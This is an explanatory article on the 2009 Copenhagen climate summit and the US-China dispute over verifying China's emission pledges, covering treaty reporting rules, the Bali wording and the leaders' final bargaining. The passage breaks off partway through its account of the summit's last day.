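# The US–China verification dispute at the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit, and what it implies for AI agreements

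## The climate talks before Copenhagen and the meaning of verification

The Copenhagen summit of 7–19 December 2009, or COP15, was the fifteenth yearly meeting of the countries in the United Nations climate convention. Governments had given themselves two years to reach a new global climate agreement there, and they failed. Late on 18 December a group of leaders agreed on a short political text, the Copenhagen Accord, and the full conference then only "took note" of it, according to *Copenhagen Climate Change Conference* (2009), a summary by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers UN environmental talks.

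One dispute at the summit was over whether outsiders could check China's emission cuts. The United States wanted such checks, and China regarded them as an intrusion on its sovereignty. Any agreement between the two countries to limit artificial intelligence would also have to settle who checks whom, and how. The climate dispute is hard to understand without some knowledge of the existing climate treaties, which required much more of some countries than of others.

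### Two groups of countries

The climate convention dates from 1992, took effect in March 1994 and had 194 parties by the time of the summit. Its aim is to stabilize greenhouse gases in the atmosphere at a level that avoids dangerous interference with the climate. It contains many commitments, but few are numerical, and it has no sanctions for a country that falls short, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *Status of the Copenhagen Climate Change Negotiations* (2009).

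The treaty text, published by the United Nations (1992), ends with a list called Annex I. It names the European Economic Community and 35 countries: the Western industrial countries, Japan, Russia and much of eastern Europe. The list includes the United States but not China, India, Brazil or the rest of the developing world. Every party had to compile an inventory of its greenhouse gas emissions, but the Annex I parties also agreed to adopt policies to limit theirs, aiming to return to 1990 levels. They had to file a first report within six months of joining, while developing countries had three years from joining or, if necessary, from receiving the money that rich countries owed them for the work. Developed countries were to go first because they had produced the largest share of past emissions.

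The list was also hard to change, because any amendment needed the approval of the country concerned. China could therefore legally remain in the category for as long as it chose, even if its economy outgrew it.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 added binding emissions targets, again only for Annex I countries. They agreed to bring their combined emissions to an average of 5.2% below 1990 levels over 2008–2012. The United States signed, but President Clinton never sent the protocol to the Senate, and in 2001 President Bush announced that the country would stay out, citing uncertain science, the potential cost, and the absence of commitments from developing countries. So in 2009 neither of the world's two largest emitters, China and the United States, had a binding target under Kyoto.

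That arrangement was under strain well before the summit opened. The Mail & Guardian's *China unveils carbon target ahead of Copenhagen* (2009) reported that China had become the top emitter of greenhouse gases. The Congressional Research Service reported that countries outside Annex I produced most current emissions, while the Annex I countries remained responsible for most of the build-up since the Industrial Revolution. Rich countries cited current emissions to argue that no agreement could work without China, while developing countries argued that the rich still owed most of the effort because of the build-up, and had not yet delivered what they promised in 1992. The European Union would not amend Kyoto without commitments from the United States. China and the Group of 77, the developing countries' negotiating bloc, blocked formal discussion of numerical targets for themselves and resisted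 attempts to sort developing countries into groups by emissions or wealth. In October 2009, at a preparatory session in Bangkok, some delegations walked out over a proposal to merge the Kyoto talks with the wider talks that included the United States.

Reporting duties followed the same line. Breidenich and Bodansky (2009) compared them in *Measurement, Reporting and Verification in a Post-2012 Climate Agreement*, a study for the Pew Center on Global Climate Change, a US policy institute now called C2ES. They gave two reasons for developing countries' lighter rules: these countries had no emission targets to test, and most had much less capacity to produce full inventories. The table sets out the rules before Copenhagen.

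| | Annex I countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions inventory | Every year | Only as part of occasional national reports |
| Years of data | Every year since 1990 | A single year |
| Gases | All six major greenhouse gases | Carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide |
| UN scientific panel's methods | Compulsory | Encouraged |
| Outside review | Every year, with a visit at least every five years | None |
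| Binding emission target | Yes, for those that joined Kyoto | None |

In practice the gap was wider than the table suggests. By April 2009, 134 of the 150 developing countries had filed a first report. South Korea and Uruguay had filed a second, and Mexico a third. China had therefore filed at most one in the fifteen years since the convention took effect. Some developing countries did more than the rules required, supplying several years of data or documenting their methods, but no outside team assessed the quality of the inventories. Breidenich and Bodansky concluded that the inventories gave no reliable basis for verifying what a developing country had done about its emissions. Part of the problem was that rich countries funded each report separately, which made it hard for a government to keep a team of statisticians together between reports.

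The United States had rejected Kyoto's targets, but as an Annex I member of the convention it still had to submit a yearly emissions inventory to foreign reviewers. It could say that it was asking China to accept a kind of review it already accepted itself, and China could reply that the United States had refused the binding target that was supposed to go with that review.

### Measurement, reporting and verification

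Negotiators abbreviated the three words to "MRV", and much of the argument at Copenhagen was about the third, verification. The words describe separate jobs, and a coal-fired power station can illustrate the difference.

Measurement means describing something in reasonably precise and objective terms, against an agreed standard. Suppose a power station burns a million tonnes of coal in a year, and each tonne releases two tonnes of carbon dioxide. Multiplying the two gives emissions of two million tonnes. Nobody has to capture any gas to get this figure, but an error in the coal's weight or carbon content makes the total wrong too. National emission figures consist largely of such calculations, which is why the Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *Reflections on MRV in an Era of Climate Policy Sluggishness* calls the process an "engineering estimation exercise".

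Reporting means disclosing the estimate and the method behind it. Government statisticians add the station's coal to the coal, oil and gas that everyone else in the country burned, convert the totals into emissions, and publish the result as the national inventory. The government files the report, not the company that owns the station. A good inventory describes its methods and data sources in enough detail for an outsider to follow the calculation and compare it with another country's. Almost every environmental treaty calls for some kind of reporting, and states seldom object, because the burden is modest.

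Verification means that someone independent checks the reported information or the procedures that produced it. For each Annex I country, the convention's secretariat assembled a team of experts nominated by governments. The team compared the country's energy statistics with those held by the International Energy Agency, and its latest inventory with its earlier ones and with other countries' data. If the coal burned in our power station had been left out of the national total, the omission might show up as a mismatch in these comparisons. At least once every five years, the reviewers travelled to the country to examine documents and underlying data, and to see how its institutions compiled and archived them. They were auditing a statistical system, which is much less intrusive than inspecting a nuclear plant for arms control.

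Even so, it was unusual. Breidenich and Bodansky point out that most environmental treaties don't provide for verification of reported data. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances, which many regard as the most successful of them, has no regular verification process and relies on checks after a complaint. Strong verification is found mostly in arms control and nuclear non-proliferation, where a state can gain from cheating and a rival's cheating is dangerous. Climate policy falls in between. Cutting emissions is expensive, so a government has a reason to report better numbers than it has achieved, but a few million tonnes of hidden carbon dioxide don't threaten any particular country.

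Who does the checking matters as much as whether anyone does. If officials from a Chinese ministry audit the power station and Beijing publishes their findings, that is domestic verification. In international verification, the checkers do not answer to the government whose figures they check. Some proposals combined the two. Breidenich and Bodansky suggested that domestic verification might be enough for actions a developing country paid for itself, with foreign reviewers examining only the country's checking procedures. They saw a stronger case for international review where rich countries had helped to pay. Six months later, C2ES's *Verifying Mitigation Efforts in a New Climate Agreement* (2009) proposed a stricter design, in which each country would verify its own unaided actions under common guidelines and expert teams would then review every country's reports, with periodic visits. Workable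 compromises had therefore been published before negotiators arrived in Copenhagen.

Developing countries also had some experience with outside checking. Under Kyoto's Clean Development Mechanism, a wind farm or methane-capture plant in a developing country could earn credits that rich countries counted towards their own targets. Accredited private auditors first had to verify each project's emissions cuts. But this applied only to projects whose owners wanted to sell credits, and the auditors did not check national emissions totals.

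### From a finding to a penalty

Verification establishes whether a figure is accurate. Deciding whether a country has broken its obligations and punishing it are further steps, and one Annex I country had recently gone through all of them.

As part of verification, a review team spent six days in Athens in April 2007 examining how Greece compiled its emissions inventory. The Greek report described a system in which the National Observatory of Athens did the technical work. Filliger (2008), in *National System Greece*, later told the Kyoto compliance body that this description held only "until this week", the week of the visit. The visit left the reviewers with doubts about whether Greece could maintain its institutional arrangements, keep competent staff and deliver on time.

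The Kyoto Protocol had a committee that could take the matter further. On 17 April 2008, its Enforcement Branch ruled that Greece did not comply with the guidelines for national inventory systems and could not take part in emissions trading, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Non-compliance Procedure of Greece Under The Kyoto Protocol*. Reuters' *Greece suspended from UN Kyoto carbon trading* reported that this was the first such ruling since the protocol took effect in 2005. A later team found that the Greek system was performing its required functions, according to a subsequent UNFCCC document in the case.

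Greece lost its trading rights because its emissions records were unreliable, not because it emitted too much. Suspension had some force, because the rest of the system could refuse to process Greek trades. Kyoto's penalty for missing an emission target was weaker. The Enforcement Branch would subtract tonnes from the country's allowance in the next period, but C2ES judged this unenforceable in practice, since a government could account for the expected subtraction when it negotiated its next target. Both penalties applied only under Kyoto. The convention, the only one of the two treaties under which the United States and China could take on new commitments together, had no compliance mechanism, so a country could accept verification under it without risking any penalty beyond embarrassment.

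### The pledges of November 2009

Both governments announced their offers within a day of each other, less than two weeks before the summit. On 25 November the White House said that President Obama would offer a cut in US emissions "in the range of" 17% below 2005 levels by 2020. Measured from 1990, the Kyoto Protocol's base year, the cut was only about 4%. The offer depended on climate legislation that the House of Representatives had passed but the Senate had not.

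China's cabinet, the State Council, followed on 26 November with a promise to cut carbon intensity, the carbon dioxide emitted per unit of economic output, by 40–45% from 2005 to 2020. The council called this "a voluntary action", according to the state news agency Xinhua's *China to cut 40 to 45% GDP unit carbon by 2020* (2009). According to the press statement, as reported by the wind-energy news site evwind, the goal would be binding at home within the national development plans, and the government would draw up new measures to audit, monitor and assess progress. In *Assessing China's Carbon-Cutting Proposal* (2009), Michael Levi, an energy specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued that the goal reflected important policy shifts of recent years but offered no significant new measures to cut emissions.

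The two pledges are different kinds of promise. The American one concerns a single quantity: emissions in 2020 should be about 83% of emissions in 2005. The Chinese one concerns a ratio, and permits emissions to grow as long as the economy grows faster. In symbols, if *c* is the cut in intensity and *G* is the size of the economy in 2020 divided by its size in 2005, then

emissions in 2020 ÷ emissions in 2005 = (1 − *c*) × *G*

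If the economy doubles, a 40–45% cut in emissions intensity allows emissions to rise by 10–20%. This fits the US Energy Department's estimate, reported in FMLink's *China vows to reduce CO2 emissions intensity 40-45 percent by 2020* (2009), that the pledge should hold the increase to 20% or less. But that estimate assumed China's economy would "at least" double, and if it triples, emissions can rise by 65–80%. The Congressional Research Service thought the pledge could hold emissions at roughly their 2009 level. The estimates depend on the growth forecast and the starting year, and the pledge sets no ceiling in tonnes.

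An intensity pledge is also harder to check, because checking it requires reliable figures for both emissions and economic output, in both the first year and the last. Suppose China reported in 2020 that emissions had grown 1.8-fold and the economy threefold since 2005. Intensity would have fallen by 40%, and China would have met its pledge. If the economy had really grown only 2.7-fold, the true fall would be 33%, and China would have missed its target even though its emissions figures were correct. An inflated emissions figure for 2005 would also make the fall in intensity look larger than it was.

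Under the rules in force in December 2009, foreign experts could check the American pledge against emissions inventories that they already reviewed every year. China did not file a yearly inventory, and the experts had no mandate to review one if it did. The inventory reviews were also not designed to audit any country's economic growth. The State Council had promised audits that might fill much of that gap, but the auditors would answer to the Chinese government.

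## What the United States demanded and why China refused

The dispute over verification goes back to December 2007, when the members of the climate convention met in Bali, Indonesia, and set the agenda for two years of talks ending in Copenhagen. They agreed on a sentence about developing countries that had two possible meanings, and they were still arguing over it at Copenhagen.

### The Bali sentence

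The UNFCCC's *Bali Action Plan* deals with emission cuts in two parallel clauses. The clause on developed countries begins with the words "measurable, reportable and verifiable", which clearly describe what those countries are to do. The clause on developing countries begins with their "nationally appropriate mitigation actions" (mitigation means limiting emissions), followed by "supported and enabled by technology, financing and capacity-building", and only then "in a measurable, reportable and verifiable manner".

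If that last phrase belongs to "actions", everything a developing country does to limit its emissions is open to verification, so outsiders could check whether China had met its carbon-intensity target. If it belongs to "supported and enabled", verification covers only the actions that rich countries help to pay for, together with the payments themselves. A target that China financed itself would then be exempt, while rich countries would have to prove that their money had arrived. Just after China announced its target, Eco-Business' *China climate goal faces test of trust* reported that industrialized countries held to the first reading and China and other developing countries to the second.

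The developing countries had chosen the word order themselves. Jhamtani and Raman's *Final hours of drama that led to the Bali decision* describes an earlier draft that opened with "measurable and reportable", directly in front of the developing countries' actions, and left out verification. On the last day India, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, proposed adding "verifiable" and putting all three words at the end. The US delegation objected, and other delegates booed it. A delegate from Papua New Guinea then told the Americans to lead or get out of the way, and the US joined the consensus. The developing countries had accepted the stronger word, "verifiable", but in a place where they could argue that it applied mainly to rich countries' help. According to Grassroots International, a US advocacy group, the bloc wanted to use the phrase to monitor the finance and technology that rich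 countries owed.

This history favours the Chinese reading, but not decisively. While defending India's amendment, South Africa's delegate told the Americans that developing countries had never before offered "measurable, reportable and verifiable" commitments, which suggests that the phrase covered their own actions. A UN negotiating note, UNFCCC (2009), listed the developing countries' actions and the rich countries' support side by side and applied the phrase to "all of the above". The South Centre (2013), a think tank of developing countries, argued that the phrase had a different object in each of the two clauses. In any case, the plan only listed subjects for "consideration" in the coming talks, so it neither obliged China to accept verification nor prevented governments from agreeing on it at Copenhagen.

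### The first ten days

A month before the summit, Todd Stern, the US special envoy for climate change, set out the American terms in his *Statement to the House Foreign Affairs Committee* (2009). He said that China and the other large developing countries must bring emissions significantly below their expected path, put those actions into an international agreement, and submit them to "a strong reporting and verification regime". He cited an International Energy Agency projection that developing countries would produce 97% of the growth in global emissions up to 2030. Without verification of these countries' actions, most of that growth would be left unverified.

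On the summit's opening day, 7 December, Stern's deputy, Pershing (2009), called for "public reporting, with maximum transparency" and a way to review what each country did. Pershing pointed out that the climate convention already required every member to compile an emissions inventory. However, China's inventory requirements were light, and nobody reviewed the result.

*Deputy Delegate Su Wei Pushes Back on EU Comparisons* (Smith, 2009) reports that Su Wei, the deputy head of the Chinese delegation, confirmed that China regarded its intensity target as a domestic matter. Su talked instead about the American target, which he calculated was a cut of 1% from 1990 levels. US officials replied that it was about 6%, according to Scientific American's *Copenhagen*, while the Associated Press put it at 3–4%. Evidently, even a pledge in tonnes, backed by inventories that foreigners had reviewed,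 left room for argument over the baseline.

Stern arrived on 9 December. He told reporters that transparency could not simply mean "Trust us, and we'll tell you what we're doing". He wanted "some type of consultative-type process" in which countries could examine one another's efforts. He also ruled out American public money for China, which held about $2 trillion in reserves. Since China would accept checks only on actions that foreigners paid for, the two positions together left very little in China for anyone to verify.

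Stern listed organizations whose scrutiny rich and developing countries already accepted, among them the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Trade Organization (WTO), to show that his request was not unusual. Chinese officials replied that week that they would subject their cuts to rigorous internal accounting but would not accept outside scrutiny, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Enforcement of nations' reduction promises is an obstacle at climate talks*. Melinda Kimble, a former US climate negotiator, told the newspaper that among the major emitters "this seems to be the biggest issue". By then, negotiators were close to agreeing on national emission cuts and short-term aid.

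By 14 December the two countries were at an impasse. *China and U.S. Hit Strident Impasse at Climate Talks* (Broder and Kanter, 2009) reported, citing negotiators and observers, that China was refusing any international monitoring of its emissions, while the United States insisted it could not support a deal without stringent verification. The Chinese government had other complaints. *US-China showdown still looms over climate talks* (Heilprin and Anna, 2009) reported on 15 December that a foreign ministry spokeswoman in Beijing had called financial support from rich countries "the key condition for the success" of the summit.

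Early on 17 December, an official involved in the talks told Reuters that China saw no chance of an "operational accord" that week. President Obama used that term for a political agreement that would start countries cutting emissions while they negotiated a treaty. China had instead suggested "a short political declaration of some sort". The official thought China's difficulty was with the process of negotiation (Mukherjee and Harrison 2009, *China sees no chance of climate deal*).

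### Steelworkers and senators

The US Senate, which had not yet passed a climate bill, shaped Stern's position. A law that made American factories pay for their emissions would put them at a disadvantage against factories that paid nothing. If making a tonne of steel releases two tonnes of carbon dioxide, and the law sets a price of $20 per tonne of the gas, American steel will cost $40 a tonne more to make. If Chinese mills face no such cost, some buyers will switch to Chinese steel, and jobs and emissions will move to China.

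Senator John Kerry, who was co-writing the Senate's bill, told delegates on 16 December that he had to be able to assure "a Senator from Ohio" that steelworkers there would not lose their jobs to China and India because those countries' efforts could not be verified (*John Kerry Speech at COP15 in Copenhagen*, 2009). He saw "nothing new or threatening" in such transparency, since nuclear arms and trade agreements already required it. He also said that under a future treaty, countries that did not make a good-faith effort "cannot dump high carbon intensity products into our markets".

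Sherrod Brown of Ohio, Arlen Specter of Pennsylvania and Carl Levin of Michigan, who all represented industrial states, were among nine Democratic senators who wrote to Obama on 3 December. According to Scitizen's *Climate Conundrum Continues in Run-up to Copenhagen* (2009), they wanted all major economies to adopt "measurable, reportable and verifiable national actions". They also wanted border adjustments, meaning charges on imports from countries that had not done enough, to start by a fixed date if suitable international agreements were not in force. VOA's *US Senators Press Obama on Climate Agenda* reported that they wanted an agreement to give priority to verification and impose consequences on countries that fell short. Grist (2009) reported that ten Senate Democrats had made similar demands in August, warning of "an international race to the bottom" as jobs moved to cheaper countries.

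Obama needed these votes. A climate bill required 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, and a treaty required 67. Republicans were unlikely to make up the difference. When the United States later offered climate aid, six of them warned that Congress would have to approve it, and one, Jon Kyl, complained that some of the money would go to China, according to PBS's *GOP Senators Warn That Climate Pledges Must Go Through Them*. Hultman, in *The Copenhagen Incarnation of Trust but Verify*, written from the summit for the Brookings Institution, thought verification was probably an important concession for winning domestic support for any agreement.

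But verifying China's national pledge would not have shown the senators whether Chinese manufacturers paid for their carbon, which was what they most wanted to know. China could meet an intensity target by building wind farms and more efficient power stations while its steel mills paid nothing. Reviewers of the national inventory would then confirm that China had kept its promise, and the Ohio mill would still have a $40 disadvantage. To set a fair border charge, American officials would need data on particular industries, and asking for that would be far more intrusive than Stern's consultative process.

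Chinese officials noticed the connection with trade. On 15 December Yu Qingtai, China's climate ambassador, warned rich countries against using climate change as an excuse for trade barriers. The BASIC group of Brazil, South Africa, India and China had already agreed to oppose any deal that did not rule out carbon tariffs. Dialogue Earth's *Kerry talks tough on China* described Kerry's remark about imports as a thinly veiled threat. For Beijing, then, an unfavourable finding by outside reviewers could be embarrassing, and the United States might also use it to justify a tariff.

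David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental group, argued that openness would protect China, since the American bills exempted countries that were doing everything they could. That is a fair reading of the bills, but it leaves open who would judge whether China met that standard. A month later, in *U.N. Climate Change Conference, Copenhagen, Denmark, December 2009* (2010), Republican staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee treated international review as a way to find where developing countries' failures might harm American competitiveness, which suggests that the Chinese had reason to worry.

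### The quarrel over Chinese wind farms

A dispute over carbon credits gave Western governments a more specific reason for suspicion. A Chinese wind farm could earn credits under Kyoto's Clean Development Mechanism only if it needed the income from selling them to be worth building. Otherwise the buyer would be paying for a cut in emissions that would have happened anyway.

In early December 2009 the UN body in charge of the scheme suspended approvals for dozens of Chinese wind farms, according to Lee's *How China Stiffed the World in Copenhagen*, a commentary for the Hudson Institute, a conservative US think tank. It suspected that China had held back planned wind farms and lowered their subsidies to make them eligible for credits. A farm that is profitable with its usual subsidy does not need credits, but it may appear to need them once the government cuts the subsidy. China had by then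 received credits worth more than $1 billion, almost half of all those issued. Its government denied any manipulation.

Lee took the episode as evidence that China's promises needed outside verification, and complained that no system for this existed. He was right about national emissions, but the wind farms were covered by such a system, and the suspension was an example of it working. An international body examined Chinese projects, had doubts and withheld approval. China was therefore already subject to outside checks where money depended on them. The suspicion was that Chinese officials had adjusted a real policy to fit the rules of a scheme that paid them, not that they had falsified emissions data. Their incentives were different under a voluntary pledge that brought no payment, although a government that wants to appear successful may also be tempted to distort its figures.

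### China's objections

Chinese officials stated some of their reasons openly. Journalists and scholars inferred others, often because the refusal seemed so much stronger than the request.

China's official argument was that it had no legal obligation to open its voluntary actions to international monitoring. Premier Wen Jiabao made this argument to other leaders on 17 December, citing the Bali plan, under which, in his reading, "only those mitigation actions supported internationally" were subject to outside verification. The vice foreign minister, He Yafei, relayed his remarks to reporters, and Xinhua's *Premier Wen* (2009) published them. Two weeks earlier, according to a US embassy cable published by Scoop, a foreign ministry spokesman had made the related argument that developing countries had no "obligation" to accept binding targets.

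This was a largely sound account of the law in force. No treaty required outside review of China's self-financed actions, and the Bali sentence was at best ambiguous. But it was a weak reason to refuse a new agreement, because governments had come to Copenhagen to write new rules. The United States had no legal duty to cut its emissions by 17% either, yet China was pressing it to promise a larger cut.

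Officials also said that outside checks would infringe China's sovereignty. This complaint had several meanings, the simplest of which was an objection to foreign inspectors on Chinese soil. American negotiators and their allies tried to answer this objection. Kerry told reporters that nobody would go to China to conduct inspections and that the work could be "done domestically as long as it's shared", according to Dialogue Earth's *Sino-American Entanglement/Misunderstanding over MRV*. Alex Wang, who ran the Natural Resources Defense Council's environmental law program in China, thought that the two sides might not mean the same thing by oversight. The worry still had some basis, because the reviews of rich countries included a visit at least every five years, and equal treatment would have brought foreign experts to Beijing.

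China's deeper objection was to foreigners judging how it governed itself. Hultman reported that China and India had argued for months that monitoring insulted their regulatory systems, which they considered sufficient and accountable to their own citizens. Science News' *Climate* reported that Wen promised the intensity target would be mandatory in the national plan and open to "supervision by law and public opinion". This offered foreigners little reassurance, since China's courts and newspapers were not independent of the government whose figures they would be supervising. But redesigning the reviews could not have fully met China's objection, because verification requires outsiders to pass judgment.

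Lucia Green-Weiskel, who worked on emissions registries in China, went further in E Magazine's *Chasing after China*, arguing that Beijing saw American demands for openness as a threat to the foundations of its political system. No Chinese official said this at the summit, and it doesn't explain why India, a democracy with a free press, also resisted monitoring. Green-Weiskel asked how Americans would feel if China demanded that international inspectors verify data from the US Environmental Protection Agency, though foreign experts already reviewed the American emissions inventory.

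Stern's examples of the IMF and the WTO were a good reply to the argument that any outside scrutiny would violate China's sovereignty, since China belonged to both organizations and accepted their scrutiny of its economic and trade policies. It later admitted foreign inspectors in fields more sensitive than climate. But the examples also weakened the American case, because China had benefited from accepting scrutiny elsewhere. WTO membership had given Chinese exporters better access to foreign markets, and audits of Chinese wind farms had led to credits that China could sell. At Copenhagen, the United States was asking for scrutiny while ruling out public funds for China and discussing new charges on its exports. Comparisons with nuclear arms control may also have hurt the American case, since those agreements assume that each side suspects the other of cheating.

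Another fear was that review would turn a voluntary pledge into a binding one. China's chief climate official, Xie Zhenhua, had said of the intensity target, "Although this is a domestic voluntary action, it is binding". He meant binding at home, and told reporters that "Chinese people stick to their word". Eco-Business reported that developing countries worried rich ones were trying to impose binding goals "by stealth". The closest official statement came a year later, at the next summit in Cancún, Mexico. *No changes for China's position on emissions* (Li and Li, 2010) reports that Liu Zhenmin, the deputy head of the Chinese delegation, insisted there that the pledge was "autonomous" and "not imposed by the outside".

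This may have been China's best-founded objection. Stern wanted the developing countries' pledges in an international agreement, not just in "a press release domestically". Kerry called for all major emitters to take on binding commitments, and the nine senators wanted consequences for failure. Review was the first of several steps that American politicians openly hoped to take, and China had practical reasons to avoid the later ones. Zou Ji, an economist at Renmin University who had recently served on China's negotiating team, expected each further cut in carbon intensity to be harder than the last, and doubted that China could reach 40% without foreign technology and money. The climate convention already provided for review of rich countries' figures without penalties. China could have accepted the same arrangement, but it would have needed some confidence that the Americans would not go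 on to demand more.

Lee offered a less flattering explanation, that Beijing feared what reviewers would find. He said provinces compiled their economic figures in about two weeks, much faster than many smaller rich countries, and rarely missed their targets. Local officials' promotions depended on meeting those targets, and the central government had few ways to check their numbers. Lee reasoned that foreign experts would discover both the bad statistics and Beijing's weak control over the people who produced them. No Chinese official gave this as a reason, and Lee presented no direct evidence that Wen was thinking about it.

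The statistical problem was real, whatever part it played in the refusal. Zou said he worried about "padding" in China's energy-efficiency figures and that carbon data could be padded too. "We don't want games with numbers on pieces of paper," he said. Inflated economic growth figures would also have made progress on an intensity pledge look better than it was. But a central government that cannot trust its local officials has its own reasons to want better checks. China already had many ways of monitoring its energy and climate policies, which the World Resources Institute's *Mitigation Actions in China* examined for lessons about international verification. Beijing may have wanted accurate figures but preferred to find the errors itself.

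The last objection was about status. Hultman, a scholar, suggested that foreign monitoring might remind Chinese and Indian audiences of an unequal relationship that both countries wanted to leave behind, though this inference about national feeling is hard to test. Officials argued more narrowly that it was unfair for rich countries, which had caused most of the problem and had promised money and technology, to demand proof of performance from others. That complaint had some merit because the United States had refused Kyoto's targets, but on review alone the Americans were asking for nearly equal treatment.

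### Clinton's offer of 17 December

Hillary Clinton, the US secretary of state, arrived in Copenhagen on the morning of 17 December and tried to break the deadlock with an offer of money. In *Remarks at the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (2009), Clinton said that the United States would help raise $100 billion a year by 2020 for developing countries' climate needs. The offer applied only if all major economies backed meaningful emission cuts and provided "full transparency as to their implementation". She said that the lack of even a commitment to pursue transparency would be "kind of a dealbreaker for us".

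China stood to gain little from the money, because Clinton spoke of focusing it on the poorest and most vulnerable countries and Stern had already ruled out public funds for China. The offer, which Lee admiringly called "a clever trap", put pressure on China through its allies. If China refused transparency and the deal collapsed, African and island states would lose their share of $100 billion a year and might blame China.

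The promise was hard to verify. The $100 billion was a joint goal. Clinton declined to specify which public and private sources it would come from, and she named no American share. The Senate staff report later estimated that others might expect the United States to contribute as much as $30 billion a year by 2020, compared with about $1.2 billion in its 2010 budget. China was targeting this kind of promise when it read the Bali sentence as requiring rich countries' payments to be verifiable too.

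Clinton accused unnamed countries of "backing away from transparency" after endorsing it several times that year, including in the joint statement that Obama and President Hu Jintao had issued in Beijing in November. That statement, as published by Beijing Review (2009), also supported the "full, effective and sustained implementation" of the climate convention, the treaty on which China rested its legal case. A government can also endorse transparency without accepting international verification, by publishing detailed figures but refusing to let anyone audit them.

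Clinton said there were "many ways to achieve transparency" and would not prescribe one from the podium, but she did want transparency to be an obligation. When a Norwegian reporter asked why the United States preferred "should" to "shall" in the text on emission cuts, Stern explained that "shall" was a word for legally binding agreements. Clinton had just used it for transparency, saying "there shall be a transparency requirement."

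He Yafei replied the same day that the $100 billion was a "good step", according to Reuters' *China welcomes 100 billion U.S. climate fund but says talks remain critical* (2009). He repeated Wen's position that China had no duty to accept monitoring, but added that it was willing to give "explanations and clarifications, if need be" and would consider "international exchange, dialogue and cooperation that is not intrusive". This was not far from the consultative process that Stern had requested eight days earlier, and neither man was asking for inspectors in power stations. Obama and Wen had one day left to settle whether China would have to answer other countries' questions or could choose which ones to answer.

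## The leaders' bargain of 18 December and the text it produced

The bargaining that decided the summit began late on Thursday 17 December, after Queen Margrethe of Denmark gave a banquet for the visiting leaders. Their officials had left them a negotiating text of nearly 200 pages with thousands of brackets marking disagreements, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. At about 11 pm some thirty leaders went back to the conference center to write something shorter themselves. Wen Jiabao was not among them. For most of the next twenty hours Vice Foreign Minister He Yafei spoke for China in that group, and he had to consult Wen before agreeing to anything important.

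### The missing invitation

The Chinese explanation for Wen's absence appeared a week later in *Premier Wen's 60 hours in Copenhagen* (2009), a state news agency report published in China Daily. According to the report, Wen heard at the banquet that the United States was about to hold a small meeting of leaders. A foreign leader had a list of participants that included China, but neither Wen nor his delegation had received notice. Wen returned to his hotel, called an emergency meeting of his staff and sent He Yafei, who protested to the organizers.

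Wen repeated the story at a press conference in March 2010, and Dialogue Earth's *Wen comments on Copenhagen* (2010) reproduced his remarks in Chinese. Wen said he decided to query the conference secretariat and have his foreign minister call Hillary Clinton, and that He Yafei told the meeting he had come uninvited. Wen added that nobody had ever explained the omission to him.

The Americans probably did not call the meeting. In *Todd Stern* (2019), an interview for the U.S.-China Dialogue Podcast, Stern said that the Danish hosts had invited the leaders, after trying for more than a week to gather a representative group of about that size. Developing countries had generally stayed away from the earlier attempts. In Wen's account, he saw a European leader holding the list, and the leader of another emerging power told him of a notice that had also come from a European, which points to the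 Danes too. A longer Chinese version, Xinhua's *Premier Wen at Copenhagen conference* (2009), blamed "a certain country" without naming it. Since China was on the list, a blunder seems more likely than a plot, but Wen had some reason to feel slighted.

The missing invitation explains Wen's absence on Thursday night better than his absence on Friday, because by Friday morning he knew about the group and still did not join it. Vidal and Watts (2009) reported that China and India were desperate to avoid being strong-armed into a last-minute deal. If Wen had attended, he would have had to answer the other leaders on the spot, whereas a vice minister could ask for time.

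### Friday morning

According to Stern, the drafting group worked until about 3 am and met again at about 8, and Obama joined it soon after landing. Wen met the Indian prime minister, Manmohan Singh, then arrived at 9:45 for a public session due to open at 10. The stage stayed empty until 11:30, and Wen waited with the other BASIC leaders around a coffee table outside the hall. Xinhua's reporters complained that nobody explained the delay. It was probably because the Danish prime minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, who had to open the session, was still with the other leaders. MPR News' *In Copenhagen, Obama offers no new emmissions cuts* (2009) reported the same day that Wen had skipped a high-level meeting.

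Wen, who spoke first, called China's emissions target a voluntary action with no conditions attached and promised to meet it "whatever outcome this conference may produce", as China Daily quoted him. Neither side could then use the target to bargain, because China had already promised to meet it without money or concessions from the United States. Wen had also given no reason why foreigners should have a say in judging whether China kept that promise.

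In *Remarks at a Plenary Session of the United Nations Climate Change Conference*, delivered at 12:32 pm, Obama (2009) asked for a mechanism to review whether countries were keeping their commitments. He said that without it, any agreement would be "empty words on a page". But he also said that the measures "need not be intrusive or infringe upon sovereignty", which was close to the language China had used the day before.

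Bellona, a Norwegian environmental group, reported that White House staff and He Yafei seemed to have settled the transparency question before the speeches. Other observers thought, correctly, that the two countries were still far apart. Obama and Wen met privately after speaking, and according to China Daily they agreed that the conference should produce a political resolution as soon as possible. The American account includes more about verification. An unnamed official gave it to reporters on the flight home, in the American Presidency Project's *Press Gaggle by a Senior Administration Official* (2009). Global Dashboard's *How “global governance” works* identified the official as Robert Gibbs, the White House press secretary. Gibbs said that the Americans had given the Chinese a draft passage on transparency, and that Obama suggested the negotiators spend an hour on it. The Chinese comments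 sounded encouraging, but Obama wanted more than "them agreeing to agree".

### What the recordings contain

Two sound files, made by accident, captured about an hour and a half of the drafting group's meeting on Friday afternoon, and they are better evidence than anyone's memory of it. *How China and India Sabotaged the UN Climate Summit* (Rapp, Schwägerl and Traufetter, 2010), in the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, quotes them at length. The published passages are about emission targets and don't mention verification.

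The draft from the night before included a goal of halving global emissions from 1990 levels by 2050. It also had two blanks, X and Y, for the percentage cuts that industrialized and emerging countries would make. Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, wanted to fill them in. He Yafei said of the 50% goal, "We cannot accept it." The environmental writer Mark Lynas, who was in the room with one of the delegations, said that China also insisted on deleting the rich countries' own target, a cut of 80% by 2050. His article (copy at The Black Vault, 2015) quotes Merkel demanding, "Why can't we even mention our own targets?"

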